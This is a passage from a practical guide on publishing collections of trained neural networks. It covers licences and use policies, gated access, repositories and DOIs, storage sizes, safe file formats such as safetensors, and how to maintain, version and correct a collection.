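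Most of the conflicts look avoidable. In the 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that searches for a licence compatible with everything an application uses, and it resolved 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications. Releasers can help by including the full licence texts with the files. Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which over 96 per cent of datasets and models with permissive labels lacked the text that their licence required.

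### How added restrictions bind a downloader

Some releasers also want to forbid uses that the inherited terms don't forbid. They can publish an acceptable-use policy, list the forbidden uses in the licence itself, or control who gets the files. These methods rely on different parts of the law, and each has gaps.

An acceptable-use policy on a separate web page normally binds people only if they agreed to it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms placed behind a link without clear notice to the user. A policy is weaker still if the model card does not mention it, as was the case with Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models when Chae and colleagues examined it.

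A responsible-AI licence (RAIL) lets people copy, change and share a model but forbids listed uses. One example is CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its list includes deception, discrimination, and some medical and legal uses. These licences commonly require anyone who passes the model on to include the original terms, even if their own code has a different licence.

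Because the list of forbidden uses is part of the licence, it can bind someone who never clicked "I agree". A person who copies the model for a forbidden purpose has no permission to copy it and may be infringing copyright. But this applies only if someone owns a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. Without one, the releaser has to show that the user accepted a contract, which is hard if the user got the files from someone who had removed the licence.

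Licence terms tend to get lost when a model is built into an application. In the 2026 study by Jewitt and colleagues, machine learning licences, the category that includes RAILs, were kept in only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. For StarCoder, a model that writes code, 314 of the 321 applications with a declared licence had one from a different category from StarCoder's. Some of those developers may have obeyed the restrictions anyway, but their own users would have no way of knowing that the restrictions existed.

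Gated access ensures that people accept the terms before they can download anything. Those terms can be demanding. Under the ImageNet agreement, researchers accept full responsibility for their use of the dataset and promise to defend the two universities behind it against legal claims. If they work for a company, the agreement also binds the company. The universities can end a researcher's access at any time.

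However, a gate controls only the official download. The universities can refuse someone further access but can't delete the copies on that person's computer. The agreement also doesn't bind someone who gets the images elsewhere, and a researcher who first finds the copy of Tiny ImageNet with the MIT label may never see the ImageNet terms. A click records agreement but not who clicked or whether they were telling the truth. If the releaser needs to know that, someone has to read each application for as long as the collection is available.

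### What 500 popular models show

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 425 (85.0 per cent) had an explicit licence, which is far above the licensing rate for Hugging Face as a whole. Only 106 (21.2 per cent) had an acceptable-use policy, and all of those also had an explicit licence.

Chae and colleagues did not count the Qwen policy, because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so counting the policy would nearly double the share of models with one, to about 40 per cent. Leaving it out seems right if the question is what a downloader is likely to see.

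They also report safety-specific fields for 376 models, or 75.2 per cent. Their evidence on what these cards cover is weaker because it depends on keywords. Their keyword list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" would count. The 256 models they place in this category may therefore include many whose cards never mention weapons. The counts for licences and policies don't have this problem.

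Permissive licences covered 61.4 per cent of the models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8 per cent had custom licences with a use policy built in, like the one for Meta's Llama models. Google's Gemma models, 3.4 per cent of the sample, had a separate use policy.

The main legal difficulty arises when a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and publishes a use policy alongside it, as Alibaba did for most of the Qwen models. Apache 2.0 gives everyone a broad, irrevocable right to use the material, and its conditions on sharing don't include obeying a policy. A user who does something that only the policy forbids can therefore argue that the licence already permitted it. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy.

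They wrongly cite section 9 of Apache 2.0 for the point that users don't have to accept the licence. That section is about offering warranties to other people. The conflict remains, because section 2 contains the broad permission and section 4 contains the conditions on sharing. Apache 2.0 does let people put different terms on their own modifications, so someone who fine-tunes an Apache-licensed model can restrict their new version, provided they don't also offer that version under plain Apache 2.0.

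A releaser can avoid the conflict by deciding whether the policy is advice or is meant to bind users. Advice belongs in the statement of intended uses. Binding terms have to be part of the licence, and the releaser should then stop calling that licence Apache 2.0.

### The proposal from Chae and colleagues

Chae and colleagues want developers to combine three documents. A safety card would inform people about the model, a standard use policy would set out what they should not do, and a licence would make the policy binding.

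The safety card requires more information about a model's history than most model cards do. Developers would name the base model and any other models that influenced it, for instance by generating its training examples or scoring its answers. They would also report how the model responds to harmful requests, including indirect ones. Anyone who fine-tunes the model would have to update or replace the card, because the parent's safety results may not hold for the new version. Listing those influences would be useful for any collection of language models, including one with an ordinary open licence.

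Chae and colleagues rewrite Apache 2.0 for their licence. They replace software terms with "Model" and "Output", and extend the permission beyond copyright to other rights. They also make the model card the official notice that people must pass on. One new section disclaims responsibility for the training data, and another attaches Meta's Llama 4 policy and lets the licensor end the licence immediately after a serious breach.

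The draft requires anyone who trains another model using the original or its outputs, and then distributes the new model, to begin its name with the original's name. This would be awkward for research on model collections, because a network trained on the weights of several thousand models could have to put all of their names first. The draft also makes users cover the licensor's legal costs in some cases, which a university may be unable to promise.

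Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits would be difficult, since violations are hard to detect and developers may lack the money to pursue them. They would rely partly on other measures, such as requiring people to acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, letting users report misuse, and having hosts remove models that are repeatedly misused. They believe clear rules would help researchers by reducing legal uncertainty. But they present no evidence that use policies reduce misuse, and they list how to measure this as an open question.

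### The case against use restrictions

Critics doubt that these restrictions can work as intended. One objection is that the wording is often vague and differs between developers. In Chae and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek's list covers military and "inappropriate" uses, whereas the Llama 4 policy has rules on disclosure and third-party tools. A collection that draws on several base models could inherit several such lists. Chae and colleagues also cite Klyman, who argues that private companies set these rules alone, and that limits on conduct are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate and have broad public support.

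Use restrictions may also lack a legal basis. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 law article by Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, to support the point that copyright is unlikely to cover weights or outputs. If that is right, a licence that depends on copyright can't be used to enforce a list of forbidden uses. Changing "copyright" to "intellectual property or other rights", as the proposed licence does, doesn't create any new rights.

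Use restrictions also prevent a licence from qualifying as open source. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative uses to judge software licences, does not allow discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans military or medical use can't qualify, however sensible the ban. Restrictions also create work for researchers, who would have to check every experiment and every combination of models against the list of banned uses. Careful people are the most likely to do this checking, and they were never the main danger.

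These objections are strongest against long, general lists of restrictions on harmless collections. For a collection of digit classifiers, a ban on deception only adds legal work. The objections are weaker when a model could do real damage and the ban is short and specific. A company with a legal department may obey a clause even if nobody is certain that a court would enforce it, and a host can cite the clause when it removes a product. Neither the clause nor the risk of removal is likely to deter someone who already intends to break the law.

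### Choosing between open, restricted and gated release

Releasers first need to check whether a base model or dataset they used comes with binding restrictions, because they must keep those restrictions on the affected files.

Where the releaser can choose the restrictions, they should ask what someone could do with these models that would be hard to do with models already public. If the answer is nothing seriously harmful, the collection should have an open licence and a clear statement of uses. NeurIPS counts non-commercial licences, usage agreements and gated access among the ways to reduce foreseeable harm, but each of them takes up honest researchers' time, so a releaser who adds one should be able to name the harm it is meant to reduce.

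If a release poses a serious danger, the choice of restriction depends on who would cause the harm. A licence restriction makes sense when the harm would likely come from companies or developers who generally follow terms, such as a firm that might build a medical product on an untested model. A gate makes sense when the releaser needs to know who has the files, and it should include a check of each applicant if one malicious user could do great harm. If a single leaked copy would be unacceptable, the releaser should keep the weights private and run approved experiments for other researchers.

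| Collection | Suggested release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers trained from scratch | Open, with links to the training images | The networks are too weak to be dangerous |
| Classifiers of artificial traffic signs with hidden triggers | Open, with a warning in every model's folder | The main risk is that someone uses one by mistake |
| Language models fine-tuned from Llama | Restricted, on Meta's terms | The base model's licence leaves no choice |
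| Add-ons that reproduce the faces of real people | Gated, with a ban on depicting those people outside research | The people did not agree to this use, and the releaser may need to contact users |
| Language models trained to help with making weapons | No public download; approved experiments only | One leaked copy could be enough to cause serious harm |

Access restrictions can differ between models in the same collection. If 20 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, the releaser can require an application for access to those 20 and leave the other 980 open. The table of seeds, settings and test results can usually stay public for all 1,000, so that researchers can check whether they need the restricted models before applying.

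## Choosing a host and promising long-term access

To make a useful commitment to long-term access, the releaser needs to name the host and give a permanent identifier that people can cite. The releaser also needs to fix the versions, so that two researchers who cite version 1.0 have studied the same networks, and provide checksums so that they can confirm this. The commitment should also include how long the host intends to keep the files and where a second copy is stored.

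### How a DOI works

A DOI consists of a prefix for the organisation that issues it and a suffix for the item. Zenodo's DOIs, for example, begin with 10.5281. When a host publishes a record, it registers the DOI with an agency such as DataCite, along with a description of the item and its current web address. A central service looks up this address and redirects anyone who follows the DOI. If the host reorganises its website, it updates the registered address, and the DOIs in old papers still work.

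A DOI is a permanent reference, but the files it points to may not be permanent. If a host removes the files, the DOI should lead to a "tombstone page", a notice that the item existed and is gone. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends including a full citation and the reason the item is unavailable. If a host closes without passing on its records, the DOI may no longer lead to any page.

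A DOI also does not guarantee that the files stay the same. In a lecture at CERN, which runs Zenodo, Nielsen (2018) told researchers that they could edit a record's description after publication but not its files. Zenodo has since relaxed this rule, and owners can now change or delete files themselves for 30 days after publication, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025). Two people who download a zoo in its first and fifth weeks may therefore have different networks under the same DOI. A careful releaser will publish a new version for any change, even during the first month.

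Hosts also identify versions in different ways. Zenodo issues a DOI for each version and another for the whole record, which leads to the latest version. A paper that reports results should cite the DOI of the exact version. In the Harvard Dataverse repository, all versions of a dataset share a DOI, so the citation needs a version number too. Hugging Face identifies every saved state of a repository by a long code called a commit hash. Researchers should record the hash, because the default download changes whenever the owner uploads something.

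Zenodo's checksums use MD5, which detects accidental damage well. But an attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so the releaser should also publish checksums made with a stronger method such as SHA-256. It helps to list one for every checkpoint in the table of models, because someone who has received a single network from a colleague can't check it against the checksum of a whole archive.

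### What the hosts offer

NeurIPS prefers four hosts for datasets in 2026: Harvard Dataverse, Hugging Face, Kaggle (a data science site owned by Google) and OpenML (an open platform for sharing datasets and experiments). Authors may use others, including Zenodo, if they supply the Croissant metadata file themselves. The NeurIPS comparison of hosts covers size limits, DOIs and gated access, but not how long each host will keep the files.

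| Host | Size limit | Identifiers and versions | How long files should last | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | 50 GB and 100 files per record, plus 150 GB to spread across records | A DOI for each version and one for all versions | The lifetime of the repository | Restricted and embargoed files |
| Harvard Dataverse | 1 TB per dataset, 2.5 GB per file | One DOI, numbered versions | Depends on the university's continued support | Restricted files |
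| Hugging Face | 300 GB per public dataset | Commit hashes; DOI on request | Depends on the company and the owner | Gated downloads |
| Kaggle | 200 GB per dataset | Numbered versions; DOI on request | Depends on the company and the owner | Private sharing with chosen users |
| OpenML | 200 GB per dataset | Dataset numbers and versions | Depends on the organisations that run it | Mainly for public data |
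| University repository | Set by the university | Usually a DOI | Often a stated minimum, such as ten years | Varies |
| Project website | Set by the team's server | None unless the team adds them | As long as somebody maintains it | Whatever the team builds |

The Zenodo limits come from its help pages, *Manage storage quota* and *Manage files*, and NeurIPS lists the limits for its four preferred hosts. These limits change. In 2018, Nielsen described a one-time increase of 100 gigabytes on Zenodo, and the allowance is now 150 gigabytes. In April, *Latest platform improvements and updates* (Guglielmetto-Chaleard, 2026) announced that owners can also request more space while preparing a deposit. The releaser should check a limit on the host's own page before planning a release around it, and get any exception in writing.

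The number of files can matter as much as their total size. In *dataset with large files*, a discussion among users of the Dataverse software, one user describes uploading about 9,000 files totalling 200 gigabytes. The record became unusable because the software took so long to list the files. Packing them into 380 files solved the problem, and the user's team now aims for no more than 100. The same user has files of over 100 gigabytes on another Dataverse site, so the 2.5-gigabyte limit is evidently specific to Harvard's site.

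Authors submitting to NeurIPS can keep a dataset private on Harvard Dataverse or Kaggle and give reviewers a preview link, but a dataset on Hugging Face or OpenML must be public when they submit the paper. This difference could decide the choice of host for a team that is still checking its models for problems.

Zenodo lets owners restrict access to the files while the description stays public. However, it stores closed files unencrypted, and its staff may view them under specific conditions. Zenodo's *Infrastructure* page therefore warns against using closed access for secret or confidential data, which makes Zenodo unsuitable for models whose leak could cause serious harm.

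### How long hosts last

"The lifetime of the repository" can mean very different things. Zenodo ties its lifetime to that of CERN, which has existed since 1954. DANDI, an archive for neuroscience data, uses the same phrase but means the lifetime of a US government grant, which currently expires in April 2029. The grant may well be renewed, but if a releaser copied only the phrase into a paper, readers couldn't tell which kind of commitment the host had made.

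Some universities promise to keep datasets for a definite minimum period. The University of Reading's *Preservation Policy* sets it at ten years from deposit, with exceptions for legal requirements and proven complaints. After that, staff may review a dataset and withdraw it, though they keep its description indefinitely. This gives the releaser a date to write down, although it sounds weaker than "the lifetime of the repository". The University of Amsterdam's repository hosts a model collection, the CNN Wild Park dataset by Kofinas and colleagues. A folder on a research group's own server is much less reliable, because it may disappear when the group replaces the machine or the administrator leaves.

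A project website is convenient for explaining a collection and offering parts of it. MLC@Home, for example, offers up to 50,000 tiny networks, with smaller subsets for people who don't need them all. But a website is a poor choice for the only copy, since a missed payment for the domain name can cut off access.

Research data repositories can also shut down. In a study summarised by The Living Library, 6.2 per cent had done so. Using a repository is still justified at that rate, but the risk is high enough to justify keeping a second copy.

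The second copy should be with a different organisation. Zenodo keeps two replicas of each file on separate servers and a daily backup in another building about 3.5 kilometres away. These protect against broken disks and many accidents, but not against CERN closing the service. The backups also go back only six months, so they may not help someone who discovers a mistake later than that. For many collections, it is sensible to keep a permanent copy on Zenodo or in a university repository, and a working copy on Hugging Face, where researchers can easily load individual models. The documentation should identify the permanent copy as the authoritative one, in case the two come to differ.

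### The 20-year promise in the 2022 collection

In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt and colleagues state that Zenodo will host their data for at least 20 years. They published the STL10 part in June 2022, so the promise for that part runs until June 2042.

In its *Principles*, archived in July 2019, Zenodo says it will retain data "for the lifetime of the repository", which it says is currently the lifetime of CERN. It adds that CERN has an experimental programme defined for at least the next 20 years. Schürholt and colleagues turned the length of that programme into a minimum storage period, which differs from Zenodo's own commitment.

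Zenodo's current *Infrastructure* page still gives CERN's programme as "the next 20+ years", the same figure as in the archived version from seven years earlier. This is reassuring about CERN, but it confirms that the figure is not an expiry date for anyone's files.

The promise would also be hard to enforce, because Zenodo refuses to sign service-level agreements, which are contracts that guarantee a standard of service. It argues that demonstrated reliability serves science better than assurances that people must buy and litigate over. According to an archived 2020 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Zenodo would move its content to other repositories if it closed. The plan is sensible, but another repository would have to accept several petabytes of data.

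The collection will probably still be on Zenodo in 2042. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with long-term plans, and Zenodo runs on top of storage that CERN needs anyway for its physics data. But *Infrastructure* also describes Zenodo as a "marginal activity" of the laboratory, and Schürholt and colleagues can't commit CERN to continuing it. They could truthfully have promised something like this, provided that their university had agreed to the last sentence:

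> The files are on Zenodo under the DOIs listed below. Zenodo intends to keep them for as long as the repository exists, which it currently ties to the lifetime of CERN. CERN has a research programme planned for at least 20 years, but Zenodo does not guarantee a fixed period. We will not ask Zenodo to remove the files except for legal, ethical or safety reasons. Our university will keep a second copy until at least June 2032.

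This version separates what the host intends from what the authors will do, and it gives one firm date that a reader can check.

Files that a host retains may still be inconvenient to download. In *Zenodo performance*, Zenodo's staff acknowledge problems with speed and reliability when demand is high, and say that adding infrastructure is "no longer sufficient". A slow or interrupted connection may hardly matter for a download of a few megabytes, but it is a serious obstacle for a collection of several terabytes.

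### How much space the models need

Software normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes. The storage for a collection is therefore

models × checkpoints per model × weights per network × bytes per weight

A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, so one checkpoint takes 44.8 megabytes. Most runs in the 2022 collection have 51 checkpoints, which take 2.28 gigabytes per run. A thousand runs of that size need about 2.3 terabytes.

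The smallest networks in the 2022 collection have 2,464 weights, so a checkpoint takes just under 10 kilobytes. A thousand of these networks, also saved 51 times each, need about 0.5 gigabytes. The releaser can upload all 51,000 checkpoints to any of the hosts above if they pack them into archives.

These sums cover only the weights. To resume training exactly, a user also needs the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, stores two extra numbers for every weight, so saving its state with every checkpoint would roughly triple the storage to 6.9 terabytes. In *Model Zoos*, Schürholt and colleagues save the optimiser state only for the final epoch. Users can continue a finished run but can't exactly resume one from the middle, which seems a reasonable compromise.

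The ResNet-18 collection is 2.3 terabytes, which exceeds every size limit in the table of hosts. The next table shows some ways to reduce it. The Zenodo and Hugging Face columns give the number of records or datasets needed, without extra allowances, if all the checkpoints of a run stay together.

| What to keep from 1,000 ResNet-18 runs | Size | Zenodo records | Hugging Face datasets | What users lose |
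|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 checkpoints, 4 bytes per weight | 2.28 TB | 48 | 8 | Nothing |
| 51 checkpoints, 2 bytes per weight | 1.14 TB | 24 | 4 | Small differences between weights |
| 11 checkpoints, 4 bytes per weight | 493 GB | 10 | 2 | Four of every five epochs |
| 11 checkpoints, 2 bytes per weight | 246 GB | 5 | 1 | Both of the above |
| Final checkpoint only, 4 bytes per weight | 44.8 GB | 1 | 1 | The course of training |

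Dropping some checkpoints is often the least harmful choice, because neighbouring ones are similar. Kofinas and colleagues trained their networks for up to 1,000 epochs but kept a checkpoint only every 10 steps. Networks usually change fastest at the beginning, so it makes sense to keep more checkpoints from early epochs than from later ones. Saving every epoch of a few runs would let users judge what is missing from the others.

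Storing weights as 16-bit rather than 32-bit floating-point numbers halves their size but keeps only about three significant digits. Near 0.1, the available values are roughly 0.00006 apart, so a smaller change late in training may be lost to rounding. That hardly matters to someone comparing the accuracy of finished networks, but it could make a study of how weights change between epochs unreliable. If the releaser converts the weights, they should measure each network's accuracy again, because the recorded accuracy is for the original weights.

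Splitting the collection preserves everything but makes it harder to use. *ReSi Benchmark Models (Vision -- Part 2)* (2024) is a Zenodo record of 45.0 gigabytes, just under the standard limit, with two large archives and "Anonymous" listed as its creator. Anonymity makes sense during conference review, but after publication the owner should add the real names, which Zenodo allows without a new version. A split collection also needs a main record that lists every part with its DOI, size and contents. Otherwise someone who finds Part 2 through a search engine may not know how many other parts there are.

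On Harvard Dataverse, the collection would need three datasets. A complete run is 2.28 gigabytes, so it just fits in one file under the 2.5-gigabyte limit. With one run per file, each dataset would have about 333 files, close to the number that worked for the Dataverse user. People could also download whole runs, which they need for a sound split into training and test sets.

A releaser could instead publish only the code, settings and seeds, and let users train the networks again. This takes almost no storage, but training a thousand ResNet-18 networks takes a lot of computation, and the results may not be identical. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order between runs, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training. New software versions can also change the results. Before relying on this option, the releaser should retrain a few networks on another machine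 and compare their weights with the originals. If the weights differ, the code can still produce a similar population, but it can't replace a particular model that somebody has cited.

### What the authors uploaded

The STL10 record of the 2022 collection, *Model Zoo*, is well within Zenodo's limits. It holds 32.6 gigabytes in six large files, one for each zoo, and two small index files. The smallest of the six is 767 megabytes. If it contains the usual 1,000 small networks that differ only in their seeds, with 2,864 weights each, the weights alone should take 584 megabytes at full precision across all 51 checkpoints. The settings, performance records and overhead of tens of thousands of separate files could easily account for the rest. The file size is therefore consistent with a complete, full-precision upload of this zoo.

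The storage needed for the ResNet-18 networks is harder to estimate. The paper gives a total of 3,844,360 checkpoints, but the Zenodo description, which seems to omit the 3,000 ResNet-18 models, gives 2,415,360. The difference is 1,429,000 checkpoints, or about 476 for each missing model. At 44.8 megabytes each, these checkpoints would take up 64 terabytes. If each model had 51 checkpoints, there would be 153,000 in total, taking up 6.9 terabytes. The two totals may count different things, but a user can't tell from them how much disk space to buy. A table listing the number of checkpoints and the download size of each zoo would show how much is needed.

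A later Zenodo record, *Model Zoo Dataset Samples for Scalable Weight Space Learning* (2024), holds 15.6 gigabytes of small samples from several zoos. One file, named for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 (epochs 21 to 25), is about 5.2 gigabytes, enough for roughly 23 networks with five checkpoints each. According to the record, the samples are for testing code, and the full zoos are available through the project website. The team's GitHub page, ModelZoos, also has a command-line tool for downloading checkpoints.

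A sample like this is very useful because people can test their code before starting a huge download. But Zenodo's retention policy covers only the files stored there, not those that a record links to. A paper that promises long-term hosting should therefore list the DOI for each zoo and say which files, if any, are available only elsewhere.

### File formats that stay readable and safe

Even if a host preserves every byte of a checkpoint, people may be unable to open it. DANDI, for instance, explicitly does not promise that deposited files will remain usable or understandable, so the releaser is responsible for that.

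The 2022 collection uses zip archives, JSON files for settings and performance, and checkpoints from PyTorch, a popular neural network library, for the weights. Zip and JSON are good choices because many programs can read them and their specifications are public. The PyTorch checkpoints are convenient for researchers today, but they have traditionally relied on pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Recent versions of PyTorch block most of this by default, but people who use older versions, or who turn off the protection to load an old file, are still at risk.

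Malicious code in a pickle file can run as soon as somebody loads the file, whereas a hidden trigger affects only a network's answers. Researchers who study poisoned models have good reason to want a format that prevents code from running on loading.

Safetensors is such a format. Each file starts with a short JSON header that lists the name, shape and number type of every block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no place for executable code, and a programmer could write a new reader from its description if the current software disappeared. TorchUncertainty's *Checkpoints*, a collection of image classifiers, uses safetensors with 16-bit weights and packs most of the models into archives of 1,024. This keeps the number of files low, but an archive of that many ResNet-18 networks holds about 23 gigabytes before compression. Smaller archives would be better for someone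 who wants only ten of them.

Safetensors stores only the weights, so users still need the architectures and software versions. The release should also describe how to prepare the input images, because a network may load correctly and still give poor answers if the user scales the pixels differently. To make all of this easy to check, the release can include one small input for each architecture and the outputs that a named checkpoint should produce. Someone who opens the collection in 15 years, perhaps with software that doesn't exist yet, can then find out within minutes whether they have loaded that network correctly.

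## Maintaining, correcting and withdrawing a collection

Even if a host keeps every file intact, somebody has to answer questions, correct mistakes and decide what to do about a faulty model. A maintenance plan lists these duties and names the person responsible for each.

The plan for the 2022 collection is only a few sentences long. Schürholt and colleagues write that they "will maintain the datasets, but invite the community to engage", and they provide code so that the community can take over if needed. A user who finds a mislabelled network doesn't know how soon to expect an answer or whether anyone would replace the file. The plan also has no review date or named successor. Some releasers promise even less, with a sentence like "We will maintain the dataset if necessary", which users can't hold them to because the releasers alone decide what is necessary.

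### How much maintenance models receive

Studies of Hugging Face give little reason to expect that a community will take over maintaining a collection. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on 1,122,334 models from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5 per cent had any comments or proposed changes. They point out that programmers can read source code and suggest edits, whereas a model is usually the fixed result of expensive training.

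Computing time is less of an obstacle to rebuilding a zoo of tiny networks. Training the whole 2022 collection took about 30,000 processor-hours, and the smallest zoos took only three hours each on a large machine. Another university could rebuild those, though perhaps not exactly.

Owners rarely correct their models either. AcaWiki's *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* summarises a study of about 380,000 repositories, in which researchers classified changes by their commit messages. About 89 per cent of the changes were improvements and only 2.5 per cent were corrections. Just 16.5 per cent of the models were in the heavily maintained group. The shares are rough, since a correction may be labelled only "update files". Low activity doesn't prove neglect, because a finished zoo is a fixed sample and frequent changes would make it less useful. A good plan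 should therefore commit the owners to responding to problems, but it needn't commit them to regular updates.

### Duties and their owners

| Duty | Possible owner | What to promise |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Data manager | A shared address and a time limit for replies |
| Publishing errata | Data manager, once a researcher has confirmed the error | A dated list next to the files |
| Issuing versions | Someone who can edit the host's record | A numbering rule, and access to old versions |
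| Accepting contributions | A researcher who can run the models | Which kinds are welcome and how the team tests them |
| Keeping the collection usable | The author of the loading code | A yearly test of the code and links |
| Telling users | Data manager | One channel for all notices, such as a mailing list |
| Handing over | Head of the research group | A review date and a successor |

Most questions will probably be about getting the models to work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, sorted 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face by topic. Access and licensing came up 137 times and running or deploying the model 121 times, compared with 36 for bugs and errors. Many of the access problems concerned Meta's gated Llama models, so the maintainer of an ungated collection would get fewer questions about access. A working example of how to load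 a model could still save the maintainer a lot of correspondence.

Unchanged files can become unusable when the software they depend on changes. According to *Bolo* (2026), many heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face failed to run with the standard code from the official documentation, often because a required package was missing. The maintainer can catch such failures by running the loading example once a year. The same script can check whether the base models and training images are still available. A dataset curator quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) described using automated scripts this way instead of waiting for users to report missing items.

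The statement of intended uses may need revising too. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of face photographs, appeared in 2007 as a test for research systems. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found that 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 were for commercial systems, compared with 41 of 49 after 2016. Until 2019, the website had no warning against judging commercial systems by these results. The owner of a model collection should reread the statement with every new version and whenever people start using the models for something new.

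Maintenance is most likely to stop when a doctoral student leaves or a grant ends. Before then, at least two people should be able to edit the host's record, and the account should belong to the group. The successor also needs the training logs and the correspondence about reported errors. If nobody can take over, carefully deprecating a dataset (telling people to stop using it) may be better than maintaining it badly, as Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. For a harmless collection, the label "no longer maintained" is usually enough.

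A stronger maintenance statement might look like this:

> Our data manager answers questions and updates the records. The head of the laboratory decides on corrections and withdrawals. Both can edit the Zenodo record. Users can report problems to the shared address in the file CONTACT. Until December 2029 we will reply within 30 days, list confirmed errors in the file ERRATA within another 30 days, and announce new versions on our mailing list. We do not plan to add models, but we welcome fixes to the code and documentation, which we will test before accepting. In December 2029 we will extend these commitments, name a new maintainer, or mark the collection "no longer maintained", which means the files will stay available but nobody will correct them.

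The period is short, but the laboratory can keep this promise, and a user can tell whether it has.

### What counts as a new version

People often change models on Hugging Face without telling users. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87 per cent of changes to weight files did not show up in the version name or the documentation. Version numbers were not very informative either, because major versions contained more changes than minor ones but the kinds of change did not differ significantly.

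The recommendation in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) is to assign a new version number whenever a data file changes. A number in three parts, like those that programmers use for software, can also show what kind of change it was. For a model collection, this rule should work:

- The first number changes if the same analysis could now give a different score. This covers changes to the weights, the labels, the split into training and test sets, or the set of models.
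- The second number changes if the releaser adds something and leaves everything else as it was, such as a new zoo in its own folder.
- The third number changes if only the documentation or loading code is different.

Under this rule, moving a single network from the training set to the test set changes version 1.4.2 to 2.0.0, even though no weights have changed. Gebru and colleagues recommend publishing an updated datasheet with each new version of a dataset.

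Old versions have to remain available because published results depend on them. The problem is already severe for commercial language models, which companies run on their own computers and can shut down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34.3 per cent of those papers relied on at least one model that the company had shut down. For 1,348 papers, the companies had shut down every one of their closed models that the paper used, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service. The conclusions may still be correct, but they are now harder to check.

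A released collection is safer because people can keep their own copies, but a copy is only useful for checking a result if the reader knows which version the researchers used. Dong and colleagues found that just 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave the exact version. The releaser can encourage researchers to report the version by including it in the suggested citation.

### Publishing errata and marking faulty models

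An erratum should state what is wrong, which versions it affects, whether it changes any results and what users should do. The conflicting checkpoint totals for the 2022 collection merit an erratum of two sentences, since users now have to reconcile them on their own. Most of the difference of 1,429,000 seems to come from a second set of 1,259,000 checkpoints, 25 for each model, which Schürholt and colleagues made by removing less important weights from the trained networks. That leaves 170,000, or about 57 for each missing ResNet-18 network, which would take up about 7.6 terabytes instead of 64.

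A faulty model is harder to deal with, because deleting it changes the sample. Suppose a collection has 100 networks labelled as poisoned, and a published detector finds 90 of them. The maintainer then discovers that four of the ten it missed contain no trigger, much like the four models NIST had to flag in TrojAI. The detector therefore found 90 out of 96, about 94 per cent. If the maintainer just removes the four networks, a new detector that finds 92 per cent of the remaining ones will look better than the published 90 per cent, although it is worse.

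The maintainer can avoid this by keeping the four networks under their old names and marking them as faulty in the table of models, with the date and the reason. The next version should include the original and corrected lists of test models, with the published methods' scores on both. Researchers can then compare a new method with old results on the original list and draw conclusions from the corrected one. If the maintainer has saved each method's answer for every model, nobody needs to run the old methods again.

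LNDS's *Deprecate datasets*, a guide for a data catalogue, applies "deprecated" to data that should not be used for new analyses but remains available for reference. That meaning also suits these networks.

The table can also flag training runs that went wrong. Schürholt and colleagues left out checkpoints with invalid numbers or extremely large weights when they analysed the 2022 collection, setting a different limit for each zoo. A column marking these checkpoints would help everyone exclude the same ones.

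A corrected version can go unused if it is released somewhere else under a new name. Luccioni and colleagues describe a study which found that up to 10 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had duplicates among the training images. The researchers replaced the duplicates and released the result as ciFAIR, but people kept using the originals. Luccioni and colleagues blame scattered hosting and poor communication. Many researchers probably also wanted scores comparable with older ones, which is a reason to publish results on both versions.

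### Changing the licence after release

A rights holder can offer the same files under a new licence at any time. Arcee AI did this in 2026 with its Trinity language models, announcing in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that the new licence covers models it had already released as well as future ones. The company gave much the same reasons as Dolan but did not discuss people who had downloaded the models under earlier terms.

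People who already have a copy of a withdrawn collection generally keep the permission its licence gave them. Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable licence. Under CC BY 4.0, the rights holder may offer the material on other terms or stop distributing it, but this does not end the original licence, which also covers anyone who later gets a copy from an earlier user. The MIT licence does not mention revocation, so it is less clear whether it can be revoked.

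Making a collection's licence more permissive is simple, but making it stricter has little effect on files that are already public. If the releaser of a CC BY collection later forbids commercial use, a company can look for an older copy and use that. New restrictions make more sense for new models released as a separate version.

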